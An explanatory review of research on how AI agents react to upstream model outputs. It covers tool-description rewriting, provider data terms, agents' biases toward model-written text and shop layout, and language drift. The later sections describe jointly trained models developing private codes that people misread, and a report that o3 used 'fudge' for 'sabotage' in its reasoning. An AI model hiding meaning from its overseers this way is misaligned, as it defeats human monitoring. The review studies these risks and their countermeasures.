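The table shows the percentage of requests that GPT-4.1 completed with each set of descriptions. The StableToolBench requests use the tools set aside for testing, while the film and music requests use services from a different benchmark.

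| Descriptions | StableToolBench, several steps | StableToolBench, one step | Film database | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5 | 59.2 | 49.5 | 34.9 |
| General guidelines only | 41.5 | 61.6 | 58.0 | 45.7 |
| Trained writer, never given summaries | 44.1 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 44.7 |
| Trained writer, given summaries early on | 44.6 | 60.7 | 74.9 | 49.3 |

General guidelines, which use no information about agents' failures, account for 8.0 of the 11.1 points gained on multi-step requests. On single-step requests, they did better than the trained writer. The summaries made a big difference only on the film database, where the test had 100 requests. The writer that never received summaries still learned from descriptions containing rules drawn from failures, so the table can't show exactly how much the failures contributed.

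The main test was also lenient, because the program ran the correct tool at each step even if the agent had chosen a different one. In a more realistic version, the program ran the tools the agent chose, and the team added as many as about 150 irrelevant or similar tools. The success rate in that version was on average 61% higher with the trained writer's descriptions than with the originals, the largest gain in the study. Vague descriptions presumably do more harm when there are more tools to mix up.

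Better tool descriptions could help a small agent more than training. Qwen3-4B completed 54.1% of the film and music requests with the original descriptions. Training the agent on tool use raised this to 55.0%, while rewriting the descriptions without training the agent raised it to 62.1%.

Guo and colleagues warn that their writer sometimes invents restrictions. These mistakes are hard to detect from agents' reactions. If a description wrongly states that a weather tool has no historical data, agents will stop calling it for historical questions, and the log will show no error because they never made the call.

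### Is one rewrite enough?

Some methods improve a description by repeatedly running an agent, collecting its mistakes and rewriting the text. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, tested whether the repetition is worthwhile. Their team at Microsoft runs a workplace chat agent that directs each request to one or more of nine skills, such as searching for people or scheduling meetings. When two skills have similar descriptions, the agent may choose the wrong one.

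They scored its choices with F1, which penalises both kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of requests that correctly reached a skill, FP is the number that reached it by mistake, and FN is the number it should have received but didn't. If a skill should get 100 requests, and it gets 80 of them plus 20 meant for other skills, its F1 is 160 / (160 + 20 + 20) = 0.80.

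The best comparison comes from a second experiment with about 16,000 ToolBench tools. For each request, a search program picked 20 candidate tools and the agent chose among them. The single rewrite used all the mistakes from the training requests at once, while each round of the repeated method used at most five mistakes of each kind.

| Method | Average gain in F1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
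| One rewrite | 4.45 |
| Up to 5 rounds | 4.24 |
| Up to 10 rounds | 4.65 |
| Up to 30 rounds | 5.07 |

One rewrite achieved 88% of the gain from up to 30 rounds. The kind of mistakes given to the rewriting model mattered little, since false positives alone worked about as well as both kinds together. A language model's first draft, written without feedback, already improved F1 by roughly 1.5 to 2 points, because many of the original descriptions were little more than placeholders.

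In the live chat agent, descriptions rewritten once averaged 79.2% F1, the same as those rewritten repeatedly and just below the 79.4% for descriptions that employees had tuned by hand. The automated process took 3.8 minutes for one skill, while an employee needed 120 minutes. That saving is useful but is based on one person tuning one skill. The test requests were synthetic, and the team replaced only one description at a time, leaving the other eight as people had written them.

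The matching averages from the live agent are weaker evidence about the effect of repetition than they suggest. For seven of the nine skills, the first draft already met the 90% target on the training requests, so the repeated process stopped before rewriting anything. First drafts averaged 78.4%, so using the agent's mistakes added only 0.8 points, about as much as scores varied between runs.

A company with many tools would probably do best to rewrite every poor description once before revising any of them again. With 40 training requests per tool, as in the ToolBench experiment, one rewrite requires 40 choices by the agent, while ten full rounds require about 400 and gain 0.2 points more. Choosing the right tools to improve matters more. Tools with a training score below 65% at the start gained 6.3 points on average, while the rest gained 0.6.

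Heavily optimised tool descriptions can also go out of date. Descriptions tuned for choices among 3 to 15 fixed tools gained at most 1.0 point when the agent had to choose from search results, while descriptions tuned in that setting gained 3.7 to 4.5 points. A company that often adds tools may do better with rewrites that take little effort to repeat whenever the collection changes.

Repeated optimisation could still be useful for other purposes. In the ToolBench experiment, the agent only had to choose a tool, and the tool never ran. Learning how to fill in a tool's parameters may take more rounds, because each failed call can expose another undocumented rule. Both versions of the method also relied on labels showing which tool was correct. Without labels, a company has only the agent's reactions, and an agent that confidently chooses the wrong skill may not react at all.

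If two skills do the same job for some requests, no description can separate them. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues suggest looking for skills whose scores improve on the training requests but not on new ones, and redesigning those skills. The idea is reasonable, but their two examples don't support it well, because after repeated rewriting both skills scored slightly higher on the main test than they did with hand-tuned descriptions.

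### Who sees the outcome?

The Microsoft team could label correct choices because it ran the agent and knew what each skill was for. Other companies in the same chain have much less information.

| Party | What it can usually observe | What it usually can't observe | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, outputs, and tool results sent back in later requests | Whether the finished work was right or useful | The model's weights |
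| Router, such as OpenRouter | Speed and errors across many hosts | Whether a valid call was the right one | Which host gets the request |
| Tool maker | The calls that reach its tool, and their errors | The person's request, and calls that agents never made | The tool and its description |
| Customer running the agent | The whole trajectory, and often complaints, refunds or corrections | How the model works inside, if its weights are closed | Instructions, tools and choice of model |

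In the Vienna example, suppose one provider supplies both models. The provider receives the search query, then the results, because the agent includes them in its next request. It can also tell that the agent searched again. After the final answer, it receives nothing more, so it can't tell whether the visitor enjoyed the museum or found it closed. If the customer uses a different company's model for the second step, the first provider doesn't even receive the search results.

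The customer might hear that the museum was closed but can't adjust a closed model's weights. The most informative evidence therefore tends to reach a company that can change only the instructions and tools around the model. A provider that runs its own agent can both see this evidence and adjust the weights, which gives it an advantage in this kind of learning.

Sometimes the provider can't even see the requests. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. According to its *Service Specific Terms*, its technology there gives it no access to customers' inputs or outputs, except for certain designated models that it may review for safety.

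### May providers train on API traffic?

Observing a reaction doesn't give a provider permission to train on it. As of late 2026, the three largest American developers don't train on paying API customers' prompts and responses by default.

OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, though it normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google doesn't use paying customers' prompts and responses to improve its products, but it does use those from the free service, and human reviewers may read them. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the terms for paid use also cover free use.

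| Service | Training on prompts and responses by default? | How a customer can allow it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | No | Opt in to data sharing |
| Anthropic API | No | Join a data-sharing programme or send feedback |
| Gemini API, paid | No | Share logs or join a discount scheme |
| Gemini API, free | Yes, outside the regions above | Already allowed |

According to Google's *Billing* page, new accounts start on the free service and stay there until they set up payment. An experimental agent may therefore supply training data until its developer begins to pay.

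Google also offers paying customers up to 50% off the price of tokens on some models if they let it use their prompts and responses (*Data logging and sharing*). This could supply many complete agent runs, but probably not a representative sample. Google tells participants not to submit sensitive or personal information, so work in medicine, law and finance is likely to be scarce. Customers who care most about price are also likely to be overrepresented.

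Voluntary feedback has a different gap, since it can show that a user disliked an answer but leave out the tool result that caused the problem. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when a user rates an answer, the company stores the conversation and may train on it. The stored copy excludes raw content from connected tools unless someone has copied it into the conversation.

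These promises cover the text of prompts and responses. Google's terms place software errors and performance metrics under its general privacy policy instead. A provider can learn a good deal from this data without training on anyone's text, as OpenRouter does when it sorts hosts by error rate.

The terms restrict customers too. Anthropic's customers own the outputs they receive but may not use the service to train competing models, and Google has a similar rule. Customers also may not analyse, train on or "otherwise learn from" the search results that Google supplies through the Gemini API. A company that wanted to train its own retriever on the documents its agent opens, as LRAT does, would need to get its search results elsewhere.

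## Do AI agents prefer the same outputs as people?

An upstream model that learns from an agent's choices learns that agent's preferences, whether or not people share them. The agent's random mistakes average out with more data, but a bias common to all its reactions remains.

Suppose an upstream model can summarise museum pages in a plain style or a polished one, and people find the plain summaries slightly more useful. A developer collects the same number of an agent's reactions to each style and trains the model towards the style the agent accepts more often. One agent is erratic but fair, and accepts 60% of plain summaries and 55% of polished ones. A second agent is just as erratic but also likes polish, so it accepts 60% of plain summaries and 65% of polished ones.

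| Reactions to each style | Chance that plain wins, fair agent | Chance that plain wins, agent that likes polish |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

With n reactions to each style, the random error in the gap between the two rates is about 0.7/√n, or 7 percentage points for 100 reactions and 0.7 for 10,000. The agents' 10-point bias toward polish doesn't shrink, so extra data only makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer. Adding more agents helps if their biases are unrelated, but not if they all favor polish.

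### A taste for model-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared preference of this kind. They started with human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models then wrote their own versions. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's text to a list of features, so the writing model received the facts but not the original wording. For papers, the model received the full text without the abstract, and for films, only the title and year.

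The same five models then compared the human version of an item with a model version, in both orders, and had to recommend one. The models were GPT-3.5, a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, so the results describe models that are now two or three years old.

For comparison, 13 research assistants (six for each kind of text) judged the versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing who had written what.

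| Text | People chose the model's version | Models chose the model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Agents and people had opposite preferences only for the product descriptions. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, but less strongly than the agents did, and there was no real difference for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

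The human evidence is limited. It comes from six research assistants, not a sample of shoppers, and unlike the models, they could answer "no preference". An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), also gives 29% for GPT-3.5's product descriptions and shows that 42 of the 322 answers behind that figure were "no preference". Excluding them raises the figure to about 34%, which only slightly narrows the gap between people and models.

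Some choosers also strongly favoured whichever option came first. Llama picked the first option in 73% of its product choices. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this bias pulls the results towards 50%, which probably makes the preference for model-written prose look weaker than it is.

Yu's letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (2025) raised three objections. The models may have reacted to surface style without recognizing that an AI wrote the text. The human texts may have been less polished, in which case part of the "bias" would be a response to quality. And if developers train models to communicate effectively, the models' preferences may reflect efficiency more than prejudice.

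Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (*Reply to Yu et al.*, 2025) answered that professionals often write product descriptions and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. They also pointed out that they had defined the bias as the models' preference beyond people's, so that prose which is better for everyone wouldn't count. They accepted that the models could be reacting to style, and that the human comparison needs larger and more varied groups.

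The argument over style and identity makes little difference for training, because an upstream model rewarded for a certain style will learn it whatever the reason for the reward. Yu's point about quality matters more, but six judges per dataset are too few to settle it.

### Does each model prefer its own text?

If each model mainly liked its own prose, a developer could reduce the problem by using a downstream agent from another company. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this with Laurito and colleagues' public data. Five writers and five choosers give a grid of 25 results for each kind of text, and on the grid's diagonal each model judges its own writing. The own-model premium is:

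γ = (average on the diagonal) − (average of the other 20 cells)

Each writer and each chooser appears exactly once on the diagonal, so neither a writer that every chooser favors nor a chooser that favors all model-written prose can create a premium.

For products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time and other models' text over the human version 77.5% of the time, a difference of 1.3 points. The difference was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. The combined estimate was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To check whether chance could explain this result, Żatuchin recalculated the difference under all 120 ways of pairing the writers with the choosers. Seventeen of them gave a difference at least as large as the real pairing.

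In Żatuchin's simulations, this design detected a combined premium of five points 97% of the time, but it provides little evidence about premiums below about four points. The models' shared preference is far larger, with all five choosing GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business, but anyone can recompute the result from the public counts.

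So for these models, switching to another company's agent would have removed very little of the bias. This may not hold for other tasks. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied models that screen job applications. According to a University of Maryland summary (2026), such models may systematically prefer résumés they wrote themselves. Żatuchin's review describes mixed results in other work, including a study of 20 models judging answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked their own down.

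Models don't always prefer AI prose either. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had models choose between literary passages by people and by AI. Without labels, they showed no overall preference for AI fiction, picking the AI passage 49.7% of the time. That share fell to 39.6% when the passage was correctly labeled as AI-authored and rose to 62.7% when it was wrongly credited to a human. These results fit the style explanation better than the idea that models favor text because an AI wrote it.

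### What shopping agents buy

Things other than text can also sway an agent. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and a general request, such as to find a good stapler for a typical person, and chooses one product. For each of eight kinds of product, the team made 500 versions of the page, each with shuffled positions, randomly assigned badges and slightly changed prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. As in the tests with search results, the shuffling separates the effect of position from that of quality.

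They then fitted a standard model of choice:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

P(j) is the probability of choosing product j, and the sum runs over all eight products. Uⱼ adds up the contributions of the product's position, badges, price, rating, number of reviews and general appeal. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row contributes 1.224 and the second column 0.557. A product in that position is therefore exp(1.781), or about 5.9, times as likely to be chosen as an identical one in the bottom right corner.

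The first two rows below apply this formula to eight identical products, each of which the agent would choose 12.5% of the time if position had no effect. The other rows start from a product that the agent would choose 10% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best position | Top row, second column: 27% | Top row, first column: 37% | Top row, third column: 20% |
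| Worst position | Bottom row, first column: 3% | Bottom row, third column: 4% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |
| With an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With a price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving from the bottom row to the top was worth about as much as halving the price, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash it was worth much less.

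Some of this behavior is reasonable. An endorsement from the shop may be real evidence of quality, and the agents' sensitivity to price was close to published estimates for human shoppers. Preferring the top row also makes some sense, since real shops tend to put better products there and the agents couldn't know the products had been shuffled. The column preferences are harder to justify because they differed from model to model. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect, and strong position effects remained when they received a plain text list with no page layout.

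In a simpler test, all the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating, so the right choice didn't depend on taste. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper product about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 15% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 29%.

The biases can also change suddenly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. For an upstream model trained to suit the preview's bias, that training would have become useless or counterproductive.

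### A seller that writes for the buying agent

Allouah and colleagues also tested how easily a seller could exploit such preferences. They ran 200 trials for each kind of product to measure how often the buying agent chose each item, then picked one item at random from those chosen at least once. They gave a second model, acting for the seller, the page, the item's features and the market shares of all eight products. This model rewrote the item's description to appeal to the buying agent, under instructions not to invent features. The team then reran the 200 trials with the new description and the same shuffles.

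| Buying agent | Average change in market share | Largest significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points | +15.4 (toilet paper) |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points | +21.8 (mousepad) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points | +23.6 (iPhone cover) |

The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the product-agent combinations, and a few large gains account for much of the average. Still, this was a single attempt, and a seller could keep rewriting a description until it worked. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates what happens when shops and sellers both learn to exploit agents in this way.

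The study had no human shoppers, so it is unclear whether the gains came from rewrites that made real features easier to find, which would help a person too, or from phrases that happen to work on the agent. Showing people the original and rewritten descriptions would have been an easy way to find out.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might search for a Mexican restaurant with parking, exchange messages with the restaurants' agents, and pay for one of the offers it receives.

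The simulation has an independent measure of how well the customer did:

U = V · F − P

V is what an order is worth to the customer if it meets every request, set at twice the average price of the items. P is the price paid. F is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. For food that costs $10 on average, V is $20. If the agent pays $9 for the right meal, the customer gains $11. If the customer also asked for parking and the restaurant has none, the customer loses $9.

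All the models favoured the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. In many cases they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but in one setting GPT-4.1 chose first offers only 4.5 times as often as third offers (60% against 13.3%).

Accepting the first good offer does no harm if later ones are no better, but it hurts customers when the early offers are poor. This may partly explain why customers did worse when their agents had more search results to consider. Going from three results to 100 lowered the total value to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, but by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

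The order of search results had little effect on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured certain positions in the mock shop. A bias measured in one setting may be absent in another, even for the same model.

### Have newer agents lost these biases?

Newer models make some simple mistakes less often. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. In the simulated market, fake awards and invented reviews often misled GPT-4o but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

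Models in the 2026 studies are still swayed by irrelevant or misleading claims, though many of the models tested are old. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) gave models shopping tasks with a known right answer and added claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" to mislead them. Accuracy fell by 18.5% to 24.5% across all the models.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such claims are worth. They gave a model two matched products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If that happened when the price was 10% higher, the sentence was worth a 10% price increase. The main experiments included 113,472 trials, and the models tested included GPT-4o, Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova.

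At equal prices, six of the claims each won at least 95% of the time and looked equally powerful, but their value in money ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. Under the same method, Jev, a model that returns a probability of choosing each option and writes no text, resisted most claims but was swayed by the strongest ones about popularity.

This also changes how to read the 89% in Laurito and colleagues' product experiment. Both descriptions were of the same product, and the prompt in the 2024 version told the model to choose even if the options were functionally identical, so style only had to break a tie. A preference that decides nearly every tie might be worth 2% of the price or 20%, and the share of wins can't be used to determine which. A natural next experiment would be to measure how large a price difference the preference can outweigh.

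The best evidence on more recent models comes from search. In Selvam and Ghosh's swapping experiments, rank had at most a modest effect on which documents GPT-5.4 cited. This effect was smaller than the position effects in the mock shop, but the task was different, so it's unclear whether today's best agents still have the biases of 2025.

### Three reasons to disagree with people

An agent may choose differently from people because it detected real quality that they overlooked, because it weighs real features differently, or because something irrelevant influenced it. A difference therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent is wrong.

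To show that the agent noticed real quality, a developer needs a measure of success that is independent of both the agent's opinion and people's first impressions, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a buyer later returns the product. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), in Żatuchin's summary, found that on tasks with checkable answers, strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly justified because those answers are right. For the product descriptions, a developer could check each text against the product, tell the human judges about any errors or omissions, and ask them to choose again. If the judges switched to the agents' choices, that would suggest the agents had been right.

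A difference in priorities should remain after that test. People would understand why the agent chose the better-rated watch and still want the cheaper one. Agents' average behaviour can hide this kind of disagreement. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) found that language models came fairly close to people's average response to each feature, but didn't reliably reproduce how people combine features or what a particular person would choose. A genuine difference in priorities should at least respond to instructions. In the mock shop, telling the agents to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to it. Telling them to ignore position had little effect, which suggests that position wasn't acting as a priority.

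Irrelevant influences are the easiest to test for, because the experimenter can change something that carries no information and leave the rest alone. Buecheler and colleagues told the model that, for one product, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and that, for the other, 1 out of 10 return it. The two statements are equivalent, yet the positive wording had one of the highest prices of any cue they tested. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is less clearly irrelevant, because popularity may be evidence of quality.

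By these tests, column and wording are irrelevant influences on the agents' choices, while the effects of ratings and price mostly reflect the agents' priorities. It remains unclear why the agents prefer product descriptions written by models. The descriptions were of the same product, so the agents can't have been choosing a better product, but they may have been choosing a clearer description.

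### From biased choices to a biased model

These experiments all measured choices, but none trained a model on those choices and checked whether it moved away from what people want. The claim that it would is therefore largely an inference.

Common methods for learning from paired choices assume that the reward difference between two options equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other. For GPT-4's product descriptions, that difference is ln(0.89/0.11) = 2.09 if models choose and ln(0.36/0.64) = −0.58 if people do. Training then multiplies the odds of writing in GPT-4's style by exp(d/β), where d is the reward difference and β controls how strongly training keeps the upstream model close to its starting point. If β is 0.5 and the upstream model starts by using GPT-4's style half the time, training on models' choices would raise that share to 98%, while training on people's choices would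 lower it to 24%.

Actual training could turn out quite differently. A reward that also depends on correct answers may outweigh the effect of style. Most upstream models already write like language models, so training may not change their style much further. And if no person reads the text, a style that suits the agent does no harm as long as the content stays correct.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models learn the preferences of whatever supplies the reward in training. Asawa and colleagues' advisers learned preferences that nobody had stated, and the seller's model in the mock shop won sales with a single rewrite and no training. A developer could test the claim directly by training two copies of a model on the same requests, one on agents' choices and the other on people's. A new group of people would then compare the outputs without knowing which copy produced them. Their judgements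 could also help correct the agents' bias.

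## Does text written for other models stay readable to people?

When training rewards an upstream model only for the downstream agent's success, any wording that works for the agent gets the same reward as ordinary language. The model's words can then gradually lose their usual meanings, which researchers call language drift.

Suppose the upstream model reads a museum's page and passes one word, "open" or "closed", to the downstream agent, which tells the person whether to go. Both models are learning, and both get a reward of 1 when the advice is right and 0 when it's wrong. For a museum that is open, three things can happen:

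| | Upstream model writes | Agent's advice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models use the words normally | "open" | Go | 1 |
| Only the upstream model swaps them | "closed" | Don't go | 0 |
| Both models swap them | "closed" | Go | 1 |

The third row earns as much as the first, although anyone who checked the message would conclude that the museum was closed.

The second row makes it hard to get from one code to the other. If the upstream model uses the swapped code a share p of the time, and the agent reads by the swapped code a share q of the time, then:

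expected reward = (1 − p)(1 − q) + p · q

Raising p changes the reward at a rate of 2q − 1. If the agent reads the words normally more than half the time (q > 1/2), training pushes the upstream model back towards English. If it does so less than half the time, training pushes the model away from English. Words that both models know well should therefore be fairly stable. Drift is more likely in words the agent is unsure of and in parts of a sentence the agent doesn't need, such as its grammar.

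### Two translators and their private English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift by training two small translation models as a chain. The upstream model translated French into English, and the downstream agent translated that English into German. Both had already learned from translated talks, so they started with ordinary English. The team then trained them together on picture captions, rewarding the upstream model with the log-probability that the agent gave to the correct German caption. The team used the English captions only to measure drift.

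They also tried adding two terms to the reward. One was fluency, measured as the log-probability of the English message under a separate language model. The other was visual grounding, which rewarded messages that a caption-matching model could link to the right picture. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | English | German |
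|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Agent only, upstream model frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, rewarded for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with fluency | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with fluency and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With no additions, the German score rose by about 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. One English message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table table", and the agent still produced a German sentence about an older man, though in a black shirt. One pair of models used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", and the agent translated it as "Kind", the German word for "child".

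Training the agent alone achieved about three quarters of the improvement, so most of it didn't depend on drift. The fluency term recovered most of the lost English quality, and grounding added about two points. Both additions also improved the German, so in this experiment the more readable messages were also more successful.

Fluency alone is not enough, because a sentence can be perfect English and have nothing to do with the picture. Relying on fluency also led the upstream model to scatter quotation marks through its captions, because the language model had learned from Wikipedia, where they are common.

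### Fluent, true and still misleading

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguished three kinds of language drift. In structural drift, the text becomes ungrammatical. In semantic drift, words change their literal meaning. In pragmatic drift, the grammar and literal meanings are intact, but a person interprets the sentence differently than the models do.

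In one study, an upstream model described one of two similar cartoon scenes, and a downstream agent had to pick the scene described. The researchers then gave people the same descriptions. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Upstream model | Success with its agent | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the reward alone | 98% | 50% |
| Caption writer, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Caption writer, then trained on the reward | 82% | 62% |
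| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen caption writer, with the reward used only to choose among its captions | 83% | 86% |

The model that learned from scratch did best with its agent but was useless to people. Training the caption writer on the reward also made it worse for people, even with the KL penalty, a standard safeguard. Only the last design clearly helped people. It drew 20 captions from the frozen writer and learned which to send, so the reward couldn't change the writer's English.

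Replacing the learning agent with a frozen one trained on human captions raised the KL-penalised model's success rate with people from 69% to 75%, still below the 78% it had before any reward training. A frozen agent can't learn a new code, but the upstream model can still exploit its quirks.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested for pragmatic drift on its own by letting the upstream model choose only among captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training adjusted the choice of caption but not how the models processed pictures, the agent succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When training also adjusted how both models processed pictures, the agent's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

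In one game the message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the agent chose correctly. The two agents may have come to use the sentence to mean a yellow hat or a darker picture. The four-point drop among people is small enough that some of it may be chance, but checking for grammar or truth would not have caught a message like this one.

### What a KL penalty can hold in place

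The KL penalty charges the upstream model for moving away from its original word probabilities. Developers still use it with language-model agents, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) includes it in its training objective. In simplified form, the model maximises:

J = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model writes "open" for an open museum 90% of the time and "closed" 10% of the time. A model that swaps the two words, writing "closed" 90% of the time, has a KL of 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 from the original. The swapped code earns no more reward than English, so even a tiny β makes English score higher overall.

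The penalty is much weaker where the original model gave several messages substantial probability. Suppose two scenes both show Mike in a hat and Jenny smiling, and the original model mentions the hat half the time and the smile half the time. The pair could adopt a private rule of mentioning the hat for the brighter scene and the smile for the darker one. Each message then has a probability of 1 instead of 0.5, which gives a KL of ln 2 = 0.69. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.07, and the success rate rises from 50% to 100%. Every message is an ordinary true sentence, but a person who doesn't know the rule can't tell which scene it refers to.

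A larger β would make the penalty for such rules outweigh their reward, but would also make it harder to learn anything useful. The penalty applies only to the upstream model, so the agent can still change how it interprets the same words.

### Passing the language through a student

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, took an idea from research on how human languages evolve. Each generation learns a language from a limited number of examples, which favours regular patterns and tends to lose oddities. Their method works in cycles:

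1. Start with an upstream model and an agent that already know ordinary language. These are the students.
2. Copy both to make teachers, and train the teachers together on the task for a limited time. They get better at it and begin to drift.
3. Have the upstream teacher write messages for many examples, and train the upstream student to imitate them, but only briefly.
4. Freeze the upstream student and train the student agent to work with its messages.
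5. Use these students to make the next teachers, and repeat.

The brief imitation in step 3 is meant to teach the student the teacher's skill at the task without its strange habits. In most cycles, the student's English was more fluent than the teacher's, as measured by a language model.

In the French–English–German game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 and kept the English score at its starting level. If the teachers train together for too long, they have already drifted by the time the student imitates them. When the team switched from seeded iterated learning back to ordinary joint training partway through, the English score fell sharply.

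I expect the method to be less effective against consistent changes in word meaning than against broken grammar, since using "punk" to mean "child" is as regular as using "child" itself.

The results fit this. Fluency improved by 11%, while a test that matched the messages to pictures showed no change in how well they conveyed meaning.

The supervised variant adds human text. An older approach, supervised self-play, trains on the task and on human text at once:

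loss = task loss + α · human-text loss

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) found that this works for a while, but the English score drops suddenly after about 150,000 steps. At that point, the two losses also began to pull the model's weights in opposite directions, perhaps because the human text came from talks and the task used captions. Raising α only delayed the drop and made the German worse.

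The combined method uses this double loss for the upstream teacher in step 2, while the upstream student is still trained only to imitate. This keeps the teacher closer to human English and avoids training the student on two conflicting goals. The combined method avoided the collapse and ended with the best English score of the methods tested, and its German was about as good as that of the others.

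### Do modern language models drift?

These experiments used small networks that produced poor English. A modern language model has a much stronger tendency to write ordinary English, which should slow drift, but most of the recent evidence is about models trained alone.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school maths. They trained some copies to imitate worked solutions and rewarded others only for a correct final answer. To measure readability, they cut the reasoning off at various points and had other small models, which weren't shown the question, predict where the reasoning was heading.

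The rewarded copies of Llama and Gemma were harder to follow than the imitators, but there was almost no difference for Qwen. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning something new. Three models are too few to establish that, and the study had no human participants.

Separately trained copies of Llama or Gemma were also worse at following each other's messages when they had learned from rewards. An agent trained alongside one upstream model might therefore not help much in explaining another model's messages.

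Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. This proof is less relevant to readability than it seems, because their measure of drift compares the model's probabilities with people's, over the reasoning and the answer together. A model that wrote plain English but never gave the wrong answers that people sometimes give would count as having drifted infinitely far. They reply that on problems people can't solve, a model needs either new reasoning or old words with new meanings. But new reasoning can still be readable.

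Fluent reasoning can also contain words whose meaning has changed. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning.

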